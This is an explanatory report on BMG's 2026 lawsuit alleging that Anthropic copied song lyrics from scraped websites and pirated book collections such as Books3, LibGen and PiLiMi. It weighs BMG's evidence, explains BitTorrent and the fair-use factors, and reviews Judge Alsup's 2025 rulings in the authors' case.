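# BMG's claim that Anthropic took song lyrics from pirated online libraries

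## Songs, pirated books and copyright: the background

In March 2026 the music company BMG sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, for copying the lyrics of songs in BMG's catalogue. Axios reports in *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* that the suit covers 493 songs. BMG says that Anthropic took the lyrics from websites and pirated collections of books, and trained Claude on them without permission or payment. Book authors had already sued Anthropic over the same pirated collections, and BMG relies heavily on facts revealed in that case.

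BMG Rights Management says in its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that it was founded in 2008, is the fourth-largest music company in the world, and holds all or part of the rights in nearly four million songs. In this dispute it acts as a music publisher, a company that owns or manages the rights in songs for the people who wrote them. A publisher sells licences, for instance to websites that display lyrics, and pays the songwriters their share. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a San Francisco company, in 2021. It released its first models to a few business partners in 2022 and to the wider public in 2023.

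### One song, two copyrights

A recorded song normally involves two copyrights. One covers the musical composition, which is the music and any words that go with it. The other covers the sound recording, which is a particular recorded performance of that composition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration for Musical Compositions* (2017) uses "Rolling in the Deep" as its example, treating the song as one work and a recording of Aretha Franklin singing it as another.

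The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* explains that a composition's legal authors are the composer and the lyricist, while a recording's are the performer, the record producer or both. Different companies commonly own the two copyrights and license them separately. A band that records a cover version uses the composition but not the earlier recording. A producer who samples a few bars of the original track normally uses both.

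Typing out a song's lyrics copies part of the composition but none of the recorded sound. BMG's complaint is about lyrics as text, both in the material Anthropic used to train Claude and in Claude's answers. The dispute therefore concerns only compositions, not a record label's rights in a particular performance.

Ownership of a composition can be split, which is why BMG claims its songs "in whole or in part". Axios points out that divided ownership can expose an AI company to several lawsuits over the same song. The owner of a US work must register it before suing in federal court, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright*, and BMG says all the songs on its lists are registered.

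### How lyrics get into training text

A language model is a program that predicts text. During training, the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage from the tokens before it. The developer's software compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the right token becomes more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. The U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, illustrates prediction with a lyric, an example it borrows from Professor Murray Shanahan. Given the words "Twinkle twinkle", a model will most likely continue with "little star", because those words usually come next in public text.

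The developer needs copies of the text to do any of this. Training on more text has generally improved predictions, so developers collect text in bulk, including song lyrics.

One source of the song lyrics in training data is the web. Publishers license lyrics to sites such as Musixmatch and LyricFind, which ordinarily show the words with the title and the songwriters' names. Anyone can read those pages, and a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, can copy them, which is called scraping. A developer can run its own crawler or download a collection that somebody else has scraped. The best known is Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages gathered over 17 years. Scraped collections made up 82% of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, also includes the captions of 173,651 YouTube videos,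 which contain lyrics where somebody has captioned a song.

AI companies often describe text copied from the web as "publicly available". The U.S. Copyright Office notes that the phrase does not mean "authorized" and may mean only that the text is on the internet. A lyric site's licence covers only that site, so anyone who copies its pages with a crawler needs a separate licence or a legal defence.

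Before training, developers clean the data they have collected. They remove menus, "next" buttons and like counts, and sometimes also the name of the author or copyright owner. US law restricts the removal of these names, which are a type of copyright management information (CMI). BMG also sues over their removal, but that claim is separate from the one about piracy.

Books are the other route, since songs have long been printed as sheet music, in songbooks tied to an album and in anthologies of a band's work. Developers value books because they are edited, rich in facts and varied in subject. A developer that collects millions of them can end up with some songbooks even if it has no interest in music. BMG Rights Management cites a Rolling Stones sheet music anthology, which it believes brought "You Can't Always Get What You Want" into one widely used collection.

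A developer can license books from publishers, buy printed copies and scan them, or download them from a shadow library, a website or file collection that offers pirated copies for free. In 2022, Anthropic downloaded books from the shadow libraries Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Another collection, Books3, is a single file of 196,640 books from an unauthorised BitTorrent source. The Pile, a dataset, includes Books3, so a developer could acquire pirated books by downloading The Pile without visiting a shadow library.

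If Claude recites a famous lyric, that is good evidence that the lyric was somewhere in its training text but poor evidence of where it came from, since the same words may appear on many web pages as well as in a pirated songbook. A claim about piracy therefore needs further evidence, such as a list of the files that Anthropic downloaded.

### What happens in a BitTorrent download

In an ordinary download, one server sends the whole file to each person who requests it. BitTorrent spreads that work among the downloaders, so a modest source can supply a very large number of people. This makes it well suited to distributing millions of free books. Bram Cohen's *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (2008) describes roughly the following procedure.

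1. Someone who has the complete file, or a folder full of files, creates a small "torrent" file describing it. The software divides the material into pieces of equal size, most commonly 256 kilobytes, and records a digital fingerprint of each piece. At that size, a one-gigabyte archive comes to about 4,000 pieces.
2. A person who wants the material opens the torrent file in a BitTorrent program. The program contacts a tracker, a server that supplies the addresses of other computers taking part. These are its peers.
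3. The program requests pieces from its peers, generally in random order, so that different downloaders hold different parts of the whole at any moment.
4. When a piece arrives, the program checks it against the fingerprint and notifies its peers that it now has that piece. They can request it straight away, long before the download is complete.
5. After the last piece arrives, the program keeps uploading until the user shuts it down.

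The design rewards people who upload. In the version Cohen describes, a program sends data to four peers at a time, mainly those sending it data fastest. One of the four places rotates every thirty seconds regardless of speed, so newcomers with no data to share can get started.

Downloading by BitTorrent normally involves uploading. BMG Rights Management goes a little further, saying that users who have downloaded a piece "instantaneously begin to distribute" it. That overstates how the protocol works. The program announces the piece at once, but sends data only if a peer requests it and the program is not blocking uploads to that peer, which Cohen calls choking. A program that blocked all uploads could still download, though probably more slowly. An uploaded piece may also contain nothing of BMG's, because a given 256 kilobytes of a torrent that bundles many books may hold no part of a particular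 songbook. It is reasonable to infer from the way BitTorrent works that someone who downloaded millions of books also uploaded a good deal, but it is harder to show that they uploaded a particular song.

### Copying, distributing and fair use

How torrenting works matters because copyright consists of several separate rights. Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to do, or authorise others to do, certain things with a work. The two rights most relevant to torrenting are the right to reproduce the work in copies and the right to distribute copies to the public. The owner also controls adaptations of the work and, for songs, public performance and display.

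According to a congressional report printed with the copyright statute, the rights to copy, adapt and distribute a work are independent, and violating any one of them is infringement. A printer infringes by making pirated copies even if he sells none, and a shopkeeper infringes by selling pirated copies that someone else printed. A BitTorrent user can do both at once. Downloading puts a new copy on the user's disk, which raises a claim of reproduction, and uploading passes pieces to strangers, which raises a claim of distribution. A defense to the first claim does not necessarily cover the second, so a company might persuade a court that it had a legitimate use for a copy of a book and still have trouble justifying why it gave parts of the book away.

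The distribution claim also raises a problem of proof. *The Making Available Right in the United States*, a 2016 report by the U.S. Copyright Office, found that courts agreed that uploading a file to a public peer-to-peer network can infringe the distribution right, but disagreed about what proof was needed. Many copyright owners argued that offering the file to the public is enough, while others wanted evidence that somebody had received it. A few commenters argued that a digital upload is not distribution, because the sender keeps the original and therefore transfers nothing. Every court that had considered that argument by 2016 had rejected it.

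All these rights are subject to fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The statute lists four factors for a court to weigh, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains along these lines:

- Purpose and character of the use: courts are more receptive to noncommercial uses, and to "transformative" ones that add something new, have a further purpose and do not substitute for the original.
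- Nature of the work: it is harder to justify copying a novel or a song than copying a technical article or a news item.
- Amount taken: copying a large part of a work counts against the user, although some courts have accepted the copying of entire works and others have rejected the copying of a small but central part.
- Effect on the market: courts ask whether the use harms the existing or future market for the work, and whether it would do substantial harm if it became widespread.

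Courts decide fair use case by case, and no number of words or lines is always safe to copy. With lyrics, the second factor, the nature of the work, initially favors the copyright owner. The third, the amount copied, may well favor the owner too, since a lyric is short and scraping or scanning copies all of it. A developer therefore has to rely mostly on its purpose in copying and on the absence of harm to the market.

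### How such a lawsuit proceeds

BMG sued Anthropic in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. A civil case there begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts it alleges, the laws it says the defendant broke and what it wants the court to do. The allegations in a complaint are unproven. Plaintiffs often make an allegation "on information and belief", which means they believe it but do not know it first-hand. BMG uses the phrase many times, including for the central allegation that its songs were among the files Anthropic downloaded.

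The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, a request for the judge to throw out some or all of the claims before either side has gathered evidence through the court. The judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. If a claim survives the motion, the plaintiff still has to prove it.

Discovery comes next, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. It is likely to produce the useful evidence for a claim about what a company downloaded several years ago. Either side can then move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide a claim or a defence without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. If there is such a dispute, the issue goes to trial. BMG has asked for a jury.

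In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a larger group with the same grievance. A judge must first certify the class, which means deciding that its members' claims are similar enough to handle together. In a suit for money, the outcome then binds every member who does not opt out. The authors sued Anthropic in a class action. BMG is suing only for itself, over songs in its own catalogue.

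## What BMG alleges about where the lyrics came from

On December 24, 2025, BMG's lawyers sent Anthropic a letter demanding that it stop infringing BMG's copyrights. BMG says Anthropic never replied and had never asked for a licence. BMG filed its complaint, case number 5:26-cv-02334, on March 17, 2026. Anthropic's silence might help BMG argue that copying after the letter was deliberate, but it is not evidence of where Anthropic got any lyrics. The downloads behind the piracy claim date from 2021 and 2022, years before the letter.

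BMG alleges that its lyrics reached Anthropic by several routes. For each one, it has to show that Anthropic obtained a particular collection of text and that the collection contained BMG's songs. It has good evidence that Anthropic obtained most of the collections: two 2025 rulings in the authors' case, a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, and some journalism. Its evidence that the collections contained its songs is weaker. The authors' case was about books, and nothing BMG cites from the rulings concerns a song. BMG mostly pleads on information and belief that its songs were in the collections, although some of the datasets are public and anyone can check them.

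### Lyric websites and Common Crawl

BMG believes that Anthropic scraped lyrics from BMG's licensees Musixmatch and LyricFind, but it names no song taken this way and cites no record of Anthropic visiting either site. Relying partly on a filing in an earlier suit by other music publishers (the first Concord case), BMG also says that Anthropic tested at least three programs for extracting text from web pages. If so, Anthropic evidently had web pages to process, but it could have got them from someone else's crawler.

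BMG also quotes the system cards that accompany each new Anthropic model, in which Anthropic describes its training data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information" from the internet, along with other material such as data from paid contractors. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in February 2026, the web text runs up to May 2025. The description is broad enough to include lyric sites, but Anthropic names none. BMG alleges that Anthropic withholds the details to hide knowing infringement, though a wish to keep them from competitors would explain the secrecy just as well.

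The evidence that Anthropic used Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages, is better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes training Anthropic language models on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered Common Crawl data and "internet books". BMG calls this an admission, and it is one for those models. But they were research models, the largest with about 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic built them before it released any version of Claude. Anthropic probably kept using Common Crawl for later models, though a 2021 paper can't establish that.

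BMG pleads on information and belief that Common Crawl contained its lyrics, including on pages from its licensees' sites, and cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article about the websites in AI training data. Again it names no song, though it should be able to identify some without Anthropic's help by searching the archive.

In the first Concord case, Anthropic acknowledged in an April 2026 brief that it had trained Claude on the lyrics at issue, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks AI copyright suits. Anthropic said the lyrics were in text collected from the web and argued that the training was fair use. Those lyrics belong to other publishers, but a crawl that collected them probably collected BMG's too, particularly if the publishers license lyrics to the same websites.

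BMG offers Claude's answers as further proof of training. It believes users have asked for and received all or much of the lyrics to "What a Wonderful World", "Kryptonite", "Uptown Funk" and "You Can't Always Get What You Want", and argues that Claude could not recite them without having trained on them. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't show where the lyrics came from, and BMG also names a book for only the last of these songs. BMG may therefore find it easiest to prove that the lyrics came from the web, but that would not support its piracy claim.

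### The Pile, two songbooks and some YouTube captions

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825-gibibyte text dataset assembled from 22 smaller ones. Two of them, Books3 and YouTube Subtitles, matter to BMG. Books3 supplies about 12% of the text a model would see in one pass through The Pile, because the designers repeated some components and counted each book one and a half times. YouTube Subtitles, which contains captions typed by people rather than generated by software, supplies 0.6%.

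BMG's most specific allegations are about Books3. It alleges on information and belief that the file contains "You Can't Always Get What You Want" in a book called *Rolling Stones - Sheet Music Anthology*, and "Beauty and a Beat" in the songbook for Justin Bieber's album *Believe*. Its source is *The Atlantic*, which published an investigation of Books3 in 2023 and later a page on the dataset's contents. BMG states outright that the captions contain "7 Rings" and "Rain on Me", citing a search tool from the news organisation Proof News.

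BMG's evidence that Anthropic used The Pile is a 2024 Proof News investigation, which reported that Anthropic and other companies had trained on the YouTube captions. The paper by Askell and colleagues, which BMG cites only for Common Crawl, also offers some support. Its sentence about Common Crawl also lists "a number of smaller distributions" and cites The Pile. The paper doesn't specify which of The Pile's 22 parts they used.

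The evidence for Books3 is more direct. BMG cites a ruling in the authors' case to show that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded the file in early 2021. If Books3 contains the two songbooks and Anthropic downloaded all of it, then Anthropic had both songbooks. Each step is easy to check, which makes this the best-supported piracy allegation about any named song in the complaint. Books3 may also be the source of the "internet books" mentioned in the 2021 paper, which must have come from somewhere other than LibGen or PiLiMi because Anthropic did not download those until mid-2022.

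However, Books3 could include a songbook without its lyrics intact. The Pile is a text dataset, and sheet music is mostly notation, with the words printed under the notes and often split into syllables. Converting it to plain text might preserve a lyric, scramble it or lose it. BMG could settle the question by quoting a passage from either songbook as it appears in Books3, but it does not.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic torrented Books3. BMG Rights Management includes it in a list of Anthropic's torrents, but elsewhere says only that a co-founder downloaded and copied it. By contrast, BMG says that a co-founder used BitTorrent to get the LibGen books and that Anthropic torrented the PiLiMi books. Gao and colleagues trace Books3 to a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private tracker, which Shawn Presser had made available. Someone else may therefore have torrented the books before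 Anthropic downloaded the file from an ordinary server. In that case, Anthropic would still have copied pirated books, but it would not have uploaded pieces of them to strangers, and BMG's allegation of distribution would fail for these two songbooks.

The captions have little to do with pirated libraries. If somebody typed out the lyrics to "7 Rings" as captions for a video, the lyrics reached The Pile without coming from a book. The captions help BMG show only that Anthropic trained on the song.

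BMG adds that the contents of The Pile and Common Crawl are public knowledge, so Anthropic "knew or should have known" that the datasets included BMG's lyrics. This claim is easier to accept about piracy in general than about any particular song. Anyone who read the paper by Gao and colleagues would have learned that Books3 came from a private tracker, but not that one of its nearly 200,000 books was a Justin Bieber songbook.

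### LibGen and PiLiMi

The rulings in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic strongly support BMG's claim that the company torrented the shadow libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded millions of books from LibGen in June 2022, and the company downloaded millions more from PiLiMi the following month. BMG says these files included books, songbooks and sheet music containing its works.

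As examples, BMG alleges only on information and belief that Anthropic torrented "Rain on Me", "Sympathy for the Devil" and "Grenade". It doesn't identify a book that contained any of them, or say which library the book came from. The allegation is therefore weaker than the one about Books3, even though the evidence of torrenting is stronger.

The allegation is still plausible. "Sympathy for the Devil" is among the best-known songs of the Rolling Stones, and it would be surprising if a collection of several million books included no anthology with the song in it. This reasoning is weaker for an obscure album track that appeared in one songbook or none. BMG expects discovery to show the full extent of the torrenting. It needs a list of the files Anthropic downloaded, which it could compare with the titles of songbooks that contain its songs, and then the files themselves to confirm that the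 lyrics are there.

BMG also alleges that Anthropic uploaded the books to other users while downloading them. It infers this from how BitTorrent works and cites no log or other record of an upload.

To show that Anthropic knew its model would reproduce lyrics, BMG cites a message from February 2022 in which Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, asked Claude for the words of Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row". BMG does not report the reply. If Claude did produce the song, it had learned it at least three months before Anthropic torrented LibGen, perhaps from web text or Books3. Evidence that early versions of Claude knew lyrics therefore suggests a source other than the two shadow libraries.

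In its March complaint, BMG says that Anthropic torrented books to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", a phrase of chief executive Dario Amodei's that BMG takes from a ruling in the authors' case. Music Business Worldwide's *BMG sues Anthropic for infringement* attributes to BMG the allegation that Amodei "personally discussed and authorized" the torrenting from LibGen, but those words are not in the complaint.

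### Printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned

Not every book Anthropic acquired was pirated. It hired Tom Turvey, who had led Google's book-scanning programme, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey talked briefly with publishers about licences but let the talks lapse, and Anthropic bought millions of printed books instead. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages and scanned them into PDF files with machine-readable text. BMG Rights Management takes this account from a ruling in the authors' case and a January 2026 article in *The Washington Post*, so it is well supported.

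BMG adds that it believes the purchases included "numerous songbooks and sheet music collections" containing its works, but it doesn't name any of the books or songs. A list of the purchases would presumably settle the matter, and Anthropic likely has invoices, since it bought millions of books.

BMG calls the scans unauthorised copies. Owning a printed songbook doesn't give the buyer the copyright in the songs, and a scan is a new copy, so Anthropic would need a defence for it. But unlike someone who downloads a pirated file, a buyer who scans a book has paid for one copy. If a particular lyric turned out to have come from a scanned book, BMG would still have a claim over the copying, but not one about piracy.

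### The central library

Anthropic kept a general collection of digital books, called the central library, separate from the datasets it chose for training. BMG relies on the rulings in the authors' case to show that the library existed and that Anthropic intended to keep the books "forever". It says the library held torrented books, scanned books and material from The Pile. It also alleges, on information and belief, that Anthropic stored the files in the format it obtained them in and chose only some of the works for training. BMG does not identify any specific song as having been in the library.

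BMG Rights Management calls the copying of works into this library "a separate standalone act of infringement". BMG separates this copying from training to get around Anthropic's defence in the first Concord case that training is fair use. If Anthropic stored a songbook but never trained a model on it, that defence does not obviously excuse the copy. Even where Anthropic did train on a songbook, it kept the original file afterwards for other possible uses.

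Under this theory, BMG would only have to show that Anthropic put a copy of a song in the library without permission, not that Claude trained on the song or ever recited it. BMG claims a corresponding loss, the licence fee that it says Anthropic should have paid for using BMG's works in the library.

A copyright owner's exclusive rights do not include a general right to stop someone from keeping a copy. BMG therefore needs to show an act of copying, either the original download or a later transfer within Anthropic's systems, and it alleges that Anthropic both copied and retained the works. Anthropic's intention to keep the books indefinitely matters mainly as evidence of why it copied them.

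### The five claims and the relief BMG wants

For all its emphasis on the library, BMG does not give it a claim of its own. The original complaint has five:

1. Direct infringement in training and outputs. This covers the copies that Anthropic made to build its datasets, and further copies that BMG says it made while cleaning the text, converting it into tokens and fine-tuning the models (adjusting them after the main training). It also covers lyrics in Claude's answers and copies in the central library.
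2. Direct infringement by torrenting. This covers downloading BMG's works through BitTorrent and uploading them to other users, as well as Anthropic's later use of the torrented copies in training, outputs and the library.
3. Contributory infringement. BMG says that Claude's users infringe when they obtain its lyrics, and that Anthropic knowingly helps and encourages them.
4. Vicarious infringement. BMG says that Anthropic profits from those users' infringement and has the power to stop it.
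5. Removal or alteration of copyright management information (CMI).

BMG has several reasons to plead torrenting separately from training. Torrenting a book ends before training on it begins, so a court could accept training as fair use and still hold Anthropic liable for how it acquired the books. BMG calls the uploading involved in torrenting a "further and separate violation" of its rights, whatever Anthropic did with the files afterwards. The two claims also require different evidence, since a song can belong in the torrenting claim even if it never entered a training dataset.

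BMG likely also makes the separate claim to seek more money. It wants statutory damages for each work "infringed as part of each distinct infringing activity", and the separate claim gives it a basis for asking a court to award damages for the same song more than once.

The torrenting claim overlaps with BMG's first claim because it also covers the later training, outputs and library copies. If Anthropic trained Claude on a torrented songbook, BMG can challenge that training under the first claim because Anthropic had no licence, and under the torrenting claim because the copy was pirated. BMG also stressed the source of the files in its public statement. A spokesperson told Music Business Worldwide that training on works from "unauthorized torrent sites" was contrary to the standards of a responsible AI company.

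Besides damages, BMG asks the court for:

- a permanent injunction, an order forbidding Anthropic to infringe BMG's copyrights or remove identifying information from its works
- an account of Claude's training data and methods, in which Anthropic would have to identify the BMG lyrics it used, explain how it collected them and name any outside suppliers
- the destruction, under the court's supervision, of all infringing copies of BMG's works that Anthropic holds, followed by a sworn report on how it complied
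- interest, legal fees and costs

As an alternative to statutory damages, BMG could choose its actual losses together with Anthropic's profits from the infringement.

BMG is requesting an account in which Anthropic would identify the lyrics that BMG accuses it of using, which shows how much BMG still has to learn. BMG can seek the same information in discovery, before a final judgment, and will need much of it to win.

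The destruction order would cover internal libraries, repositories and storage systems, whether or not Anthropic meant to train on the copies in them. Anthropic would have to destroy even a songbook that it downloaded from LibGen and kept only in its central library. BMG doesn't expressly ask for any Claude model to be destroyed, but it says elsewhere in the complaint that the models memorise their training text, so it might argue later that a model contains infringing copies. No order against Anthropic would recover the pieces that it had already uploaded to other BitTorrent users.

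### What the 493 works are

BMG attached two lists of songs to the complaint. Exhibit A lists compositions that BMG says Anthropic infringed through training and outputs, and BMG also uses it for the contributory, vicarious and CMI claims. Exhibit B lists compositions that BMG says Anthropic infringed through torrenting. There is no list for the central library. BMG describes both exhibits as examples rather than complete lists, so it could seek to add songs if it finds more in discovery.

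The main text of the complaint contains no total. The figure of 493 comes from press reports, including one by Music Business Worldwide. Manatt, BMG's law firm, gives the number as "nearly 500", and Claims Journal (2026) refers to hundreds of copyrights. None of these sources divides the total between the exhibits, so the split is unknown, as is the number of songs on both lists.

The two lists probably overlap. In the text of the complaint, BMG names nine of the 493 songs. It connects six of them with a particular source, and one of those, "Rain on Me", with two. BMG says the song's lyrics were in the YouTube captions in The Pile, which would put it on the list for training, and also that Anthropic torrented it, which would put it on the other list. A song printed in a pirated book and also posted on lyric sites could easily qualify for both.

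The figure of 493 should therefore not be read as the number of songs BMG says Anthropic pirated. If, hypothetically, all 493 were on Exhibit A and 40 of them were also on Exhibit B, the torrenting claim would concern 40 songs. If the figure counts entries on the two lists rather than different songs, the whole case involves fewer than 493 songs. Manatt says Anthropic used all of the nearly 500 works to train Claude, which would fit a long Exhibit A, but a law firm's short announcement is weak evidence of how its client arranged the exhibits.

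BMG has since amended the complaint. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), the CMI claim is now third rather than fifth, so BMG has dropped, merged or reordered some of the original claims. It is unknown whether BMG also changed the lists of songs.

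## The authors' case: the fair-use ruling of June 2025

BMG takes most of its facts about the pirated books from a case to which it was not a party. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books. Anthropic asked the judge, William Alsup, for an early ruling that all its copying was fair use. Alsup ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), dated June 23, that training Claude on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. He did not grant Anthropic that ruling for its library of pirated copies.

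Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup had to read disputed evidence in the authors' favour. His order therefore gives the authors' version of any disputed facts, and the two sides settled before a jury could hear either version. BMG cannot just quote the order as proof and will need the underlying messages and download records. Still, Anthropic would have trouble denying the main events. In a second order that July, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup wrote that there was "no question" Anthropic had torrented five million files from LibGen and two million from PiLiMi.

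### What Anthropic downloaded and kept

Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021. In June 2021 he used BitTorrent to copy at least five million books from LibGen. When PiLiMi, a copy of the shadow library Z-Library, became available, Mann told colleagues it was "just in time!", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved". In July 2022 Anthropic torrented at least two million more books from PiLiMi. Its engineers had compared PiLiMi's seven million books with those they had from LibGen, and took only the ones they lacked. According to Alsup, Mann knew that Books3 and LibGen were pirated, and Anthropic knew the same of PiLiMi.

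BMG's complaint puts the LibGen download a year later, in June 2022, which looks like a mistake. Alsup gives June 2021 in both orders, and Anthropic (2025) also gave 2021 in a July 2025 motion. The 2021 date puts the download eight months before Tom Brown's request for "Desolation Row" in February 2022, so Claude could have learned the song from a LibGen book. It also means LibGen could have supplied some of the "internet books" in Anthropic's 2021 research paper.

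The LibGen and PiLiMi books were ordinary e-book files, including PDFs, which can preserve a songbook's pages as printed, while Books3 held only extracted text. In Books3, 1,284 files were empty and about 3,750 more were incomplete, and either of the two songbooks that BMG names could be among them. In his account of the downloads, Alsup first mentions BitTorrent when he gets to LibGen, which suggests that Mann got Books3 by an ordinary download.

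Anthropic also downloaded catalogues of LibGen and PiLiMi that list each book's title, author, publisher and ISBN, along with a digital fingerprint of the file. These catalogues are a good place for BMG to start looking for songbooks. It would have to check the results against the files themselves, partly because the PiLiMi catalogue includes the five million books that Anthropic chose not to take. Books3 has only filenames, some as uninformative as "math".

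Alsup used Dario Amodei's phrase "legal/practice/business slog" much as BMG does, writing that Anthropic could have bought books in many places but preferred to steal them. But he also used it to describe Tom Turvey's job from February 2024, which was to obtain books with as little slog as possible. He cited the same document both times but didn't give its date or the sentence around the phrase. The remark is decent evidence that Amodei found the lawful routes tedious, but on its own it does not show that he approved any particular download.

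Anthropic put the pirated books, and later the scanned ones, in what it called a "research library" or "generalized data area". It planned to "store everything forever" because it saw "no compelling reason to delete a book". Hundreds of engineers had access. They picked sets of books for training, tested how different selections affected the models, and used portions of all three pirated collections. Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". It stopped, which led to a "performance hit" in its models, but it kept the books.

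Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the pirated books it used for training. The company gave the authors a spreadsheet showing which data went into various training mixes, then took it back in April 2025. Judge Alsup counted the missing information against Anthropic, because a defendant who claims fair use has to prove it. BMG will presumably ask for the same spreadsheet.

### Why the library counted as a separate use

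The four fair-use factors apply to a "use" of a work, so a court first has to decide how many uses there were. Anthropic said there was one use, copying the books to train language models, and that downloading them was part of it. The authors said there were at least two, building a library and then training models on selections from it.

Alsup sided with the authors. He relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court told courts to judge each use separately and to look at what the copier did with the work rather than what it intended. He also drew on an older case about the oil company Texaco, which had paid for the scientific journals in its central library. The copies its researchers kept in their own offices infringed, but those occasionally used in the laboratory were plausibly fair.

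In Alsup's view, Anthropic's conduct fitted this pattern. It had downloaded books that it never used for training, and had kept others after deciding never to train on them again. It had also told outsiders that it was building a research library. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which needs to keep the texts it compares against, a language model does not need the books after training.

Anthropic's lawyer had conceded some of this at the hearing. Alsup had asked about a person who pirates a book to review it. As he recalled that August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), the lawyer replied that one should ask whether the person kept the copy afterwards or had "dual purposes", and Anthropic had kept every copy.

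### The three results

Having separated the uses, Alsup applied the four factors to each.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of bought books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount taken | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
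| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not excused; trial to follow |

Alsup found training "transformative — spectacularly so", and compared Claude to a reader who learns to write by studying good books. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. This did not change the result, because Anthropic filtered the models' output and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Because Anthropic needed billions of words, he considered copying any one book about as reasonable as copying any other. The authors feared a flood of competing books, but Alsup likened this to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write. He accepted that a market in training licences could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle the authors to it.

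Alsup approved the training without separating lawfully acquired copies from pirated ones, although Anthropic had trained on parts of the pirated collections too. This is a problem for the part of BMG's torrenting claim that covers later training on torrented songbooks. In *District court refuses to certify fair use decision for early appellate review*, the law firm Merchant & Gould describes the ruling more narrowly, as one about "lawfully acquired and digitized books".

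Anthropic argued that scanning the books was fair because it served training, but Alsup approved the scanning on narrower grounds. He relied on the fact that Anthropic had bought each printed book and then destroyed it, leaving one digital copy in its place. The number of copies did not increase, and there was no evidence that any digital copy had left the company.

Alsup found that every fair-use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had downloaded the books to get a library without paying for one, and in his words "piracy was the point". Anthropic cited earlier cases that had excused copying as a step towards something new. Alsup thought these cases helped the authors more, because Anthropic had neither bought its first copies nor deleted them. In *Sega v. Accolade*, a software company copied game code to work out how to make compatible games, but it had bought the cartridges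 first. In *Kelly v. Arriba*, a search engine copied full-size pictures to make thumbnails, then deleted the full-size copies immediately.

The nature of the books counted against Anthropic for all three uses, because they were expressive works and Anthropic had valued them for their good writing. The amount copied was harder to defend for the library than for training. Alsup wrote that if the aim was to collect every book in case some proved useful, "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much".

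Alsup found that the pirated books had displaced sales "copy for copy". Anthropic argued that the effect of one missed sale was too small to matter. Alsup said the court had to consider what would happen if anyone could legally take a book they could have bought, as long as they loosely intended to make some fair use of it later.

The judge went further, writing that pirating a book that is on sale is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately puts it to a fair use and then discards it. BMG will surely want to quote this passage. But he added that he need not decide the case on that rule, since Anthropic had kept its copies, so the passage is his opinion and not part of what he decided. BMG may not need it, because if Anthropic kept its songbooks along with everything else, the narrower reasoning about kept copies covers them.

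### Objections to separating the uses

In July 2025 Anthropic asked Alsup to let it appeal immediately or to reconsider. It argued that a court should judge copying by its ultimate purpose rather than break it into steps. Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court had taken that approach in a similar case against Meta, two days after Alsup's ruling.

Alsup answered that Anthropic's rule would let a company pirate everything and keep it indefinitely, as long as it used some of the material for training. He thought this could not be reconciled with the third fair-use factor, which compares the amount taken with the purpose claimed. Anthropic had still not told him which books it had used.

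That is a good answer for books that Anthropic never trained on, but it is less satisfying for a book that Anthropic did train on, where the main difference between the two uses is that the company kept the file afterwards. It isn't obvious why keeping a file should change the legal character of the original download. Alsup would reply that Anthropic wanted a permanent library from the start, and that keeping the files is evidence of this. A jury might have accepted that, but Anthropic said it could show at trial that training was the only use.

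Anthropic also objected that the authors had never accused it of building a library. It said they had agreed that it downloaded the books to train its models, so it had no chance to rebut a theory that first appeared in the judge's order. Alsup replied that the authors had called the downloading a "standalone act of infringement", that both sides had argued over precedents about library-building, and that Anthropic itself had described collecting books as a stage before training. Anthropic cannot raise the same objection against BMG, which expressly alleges that Anthropic built a central library.

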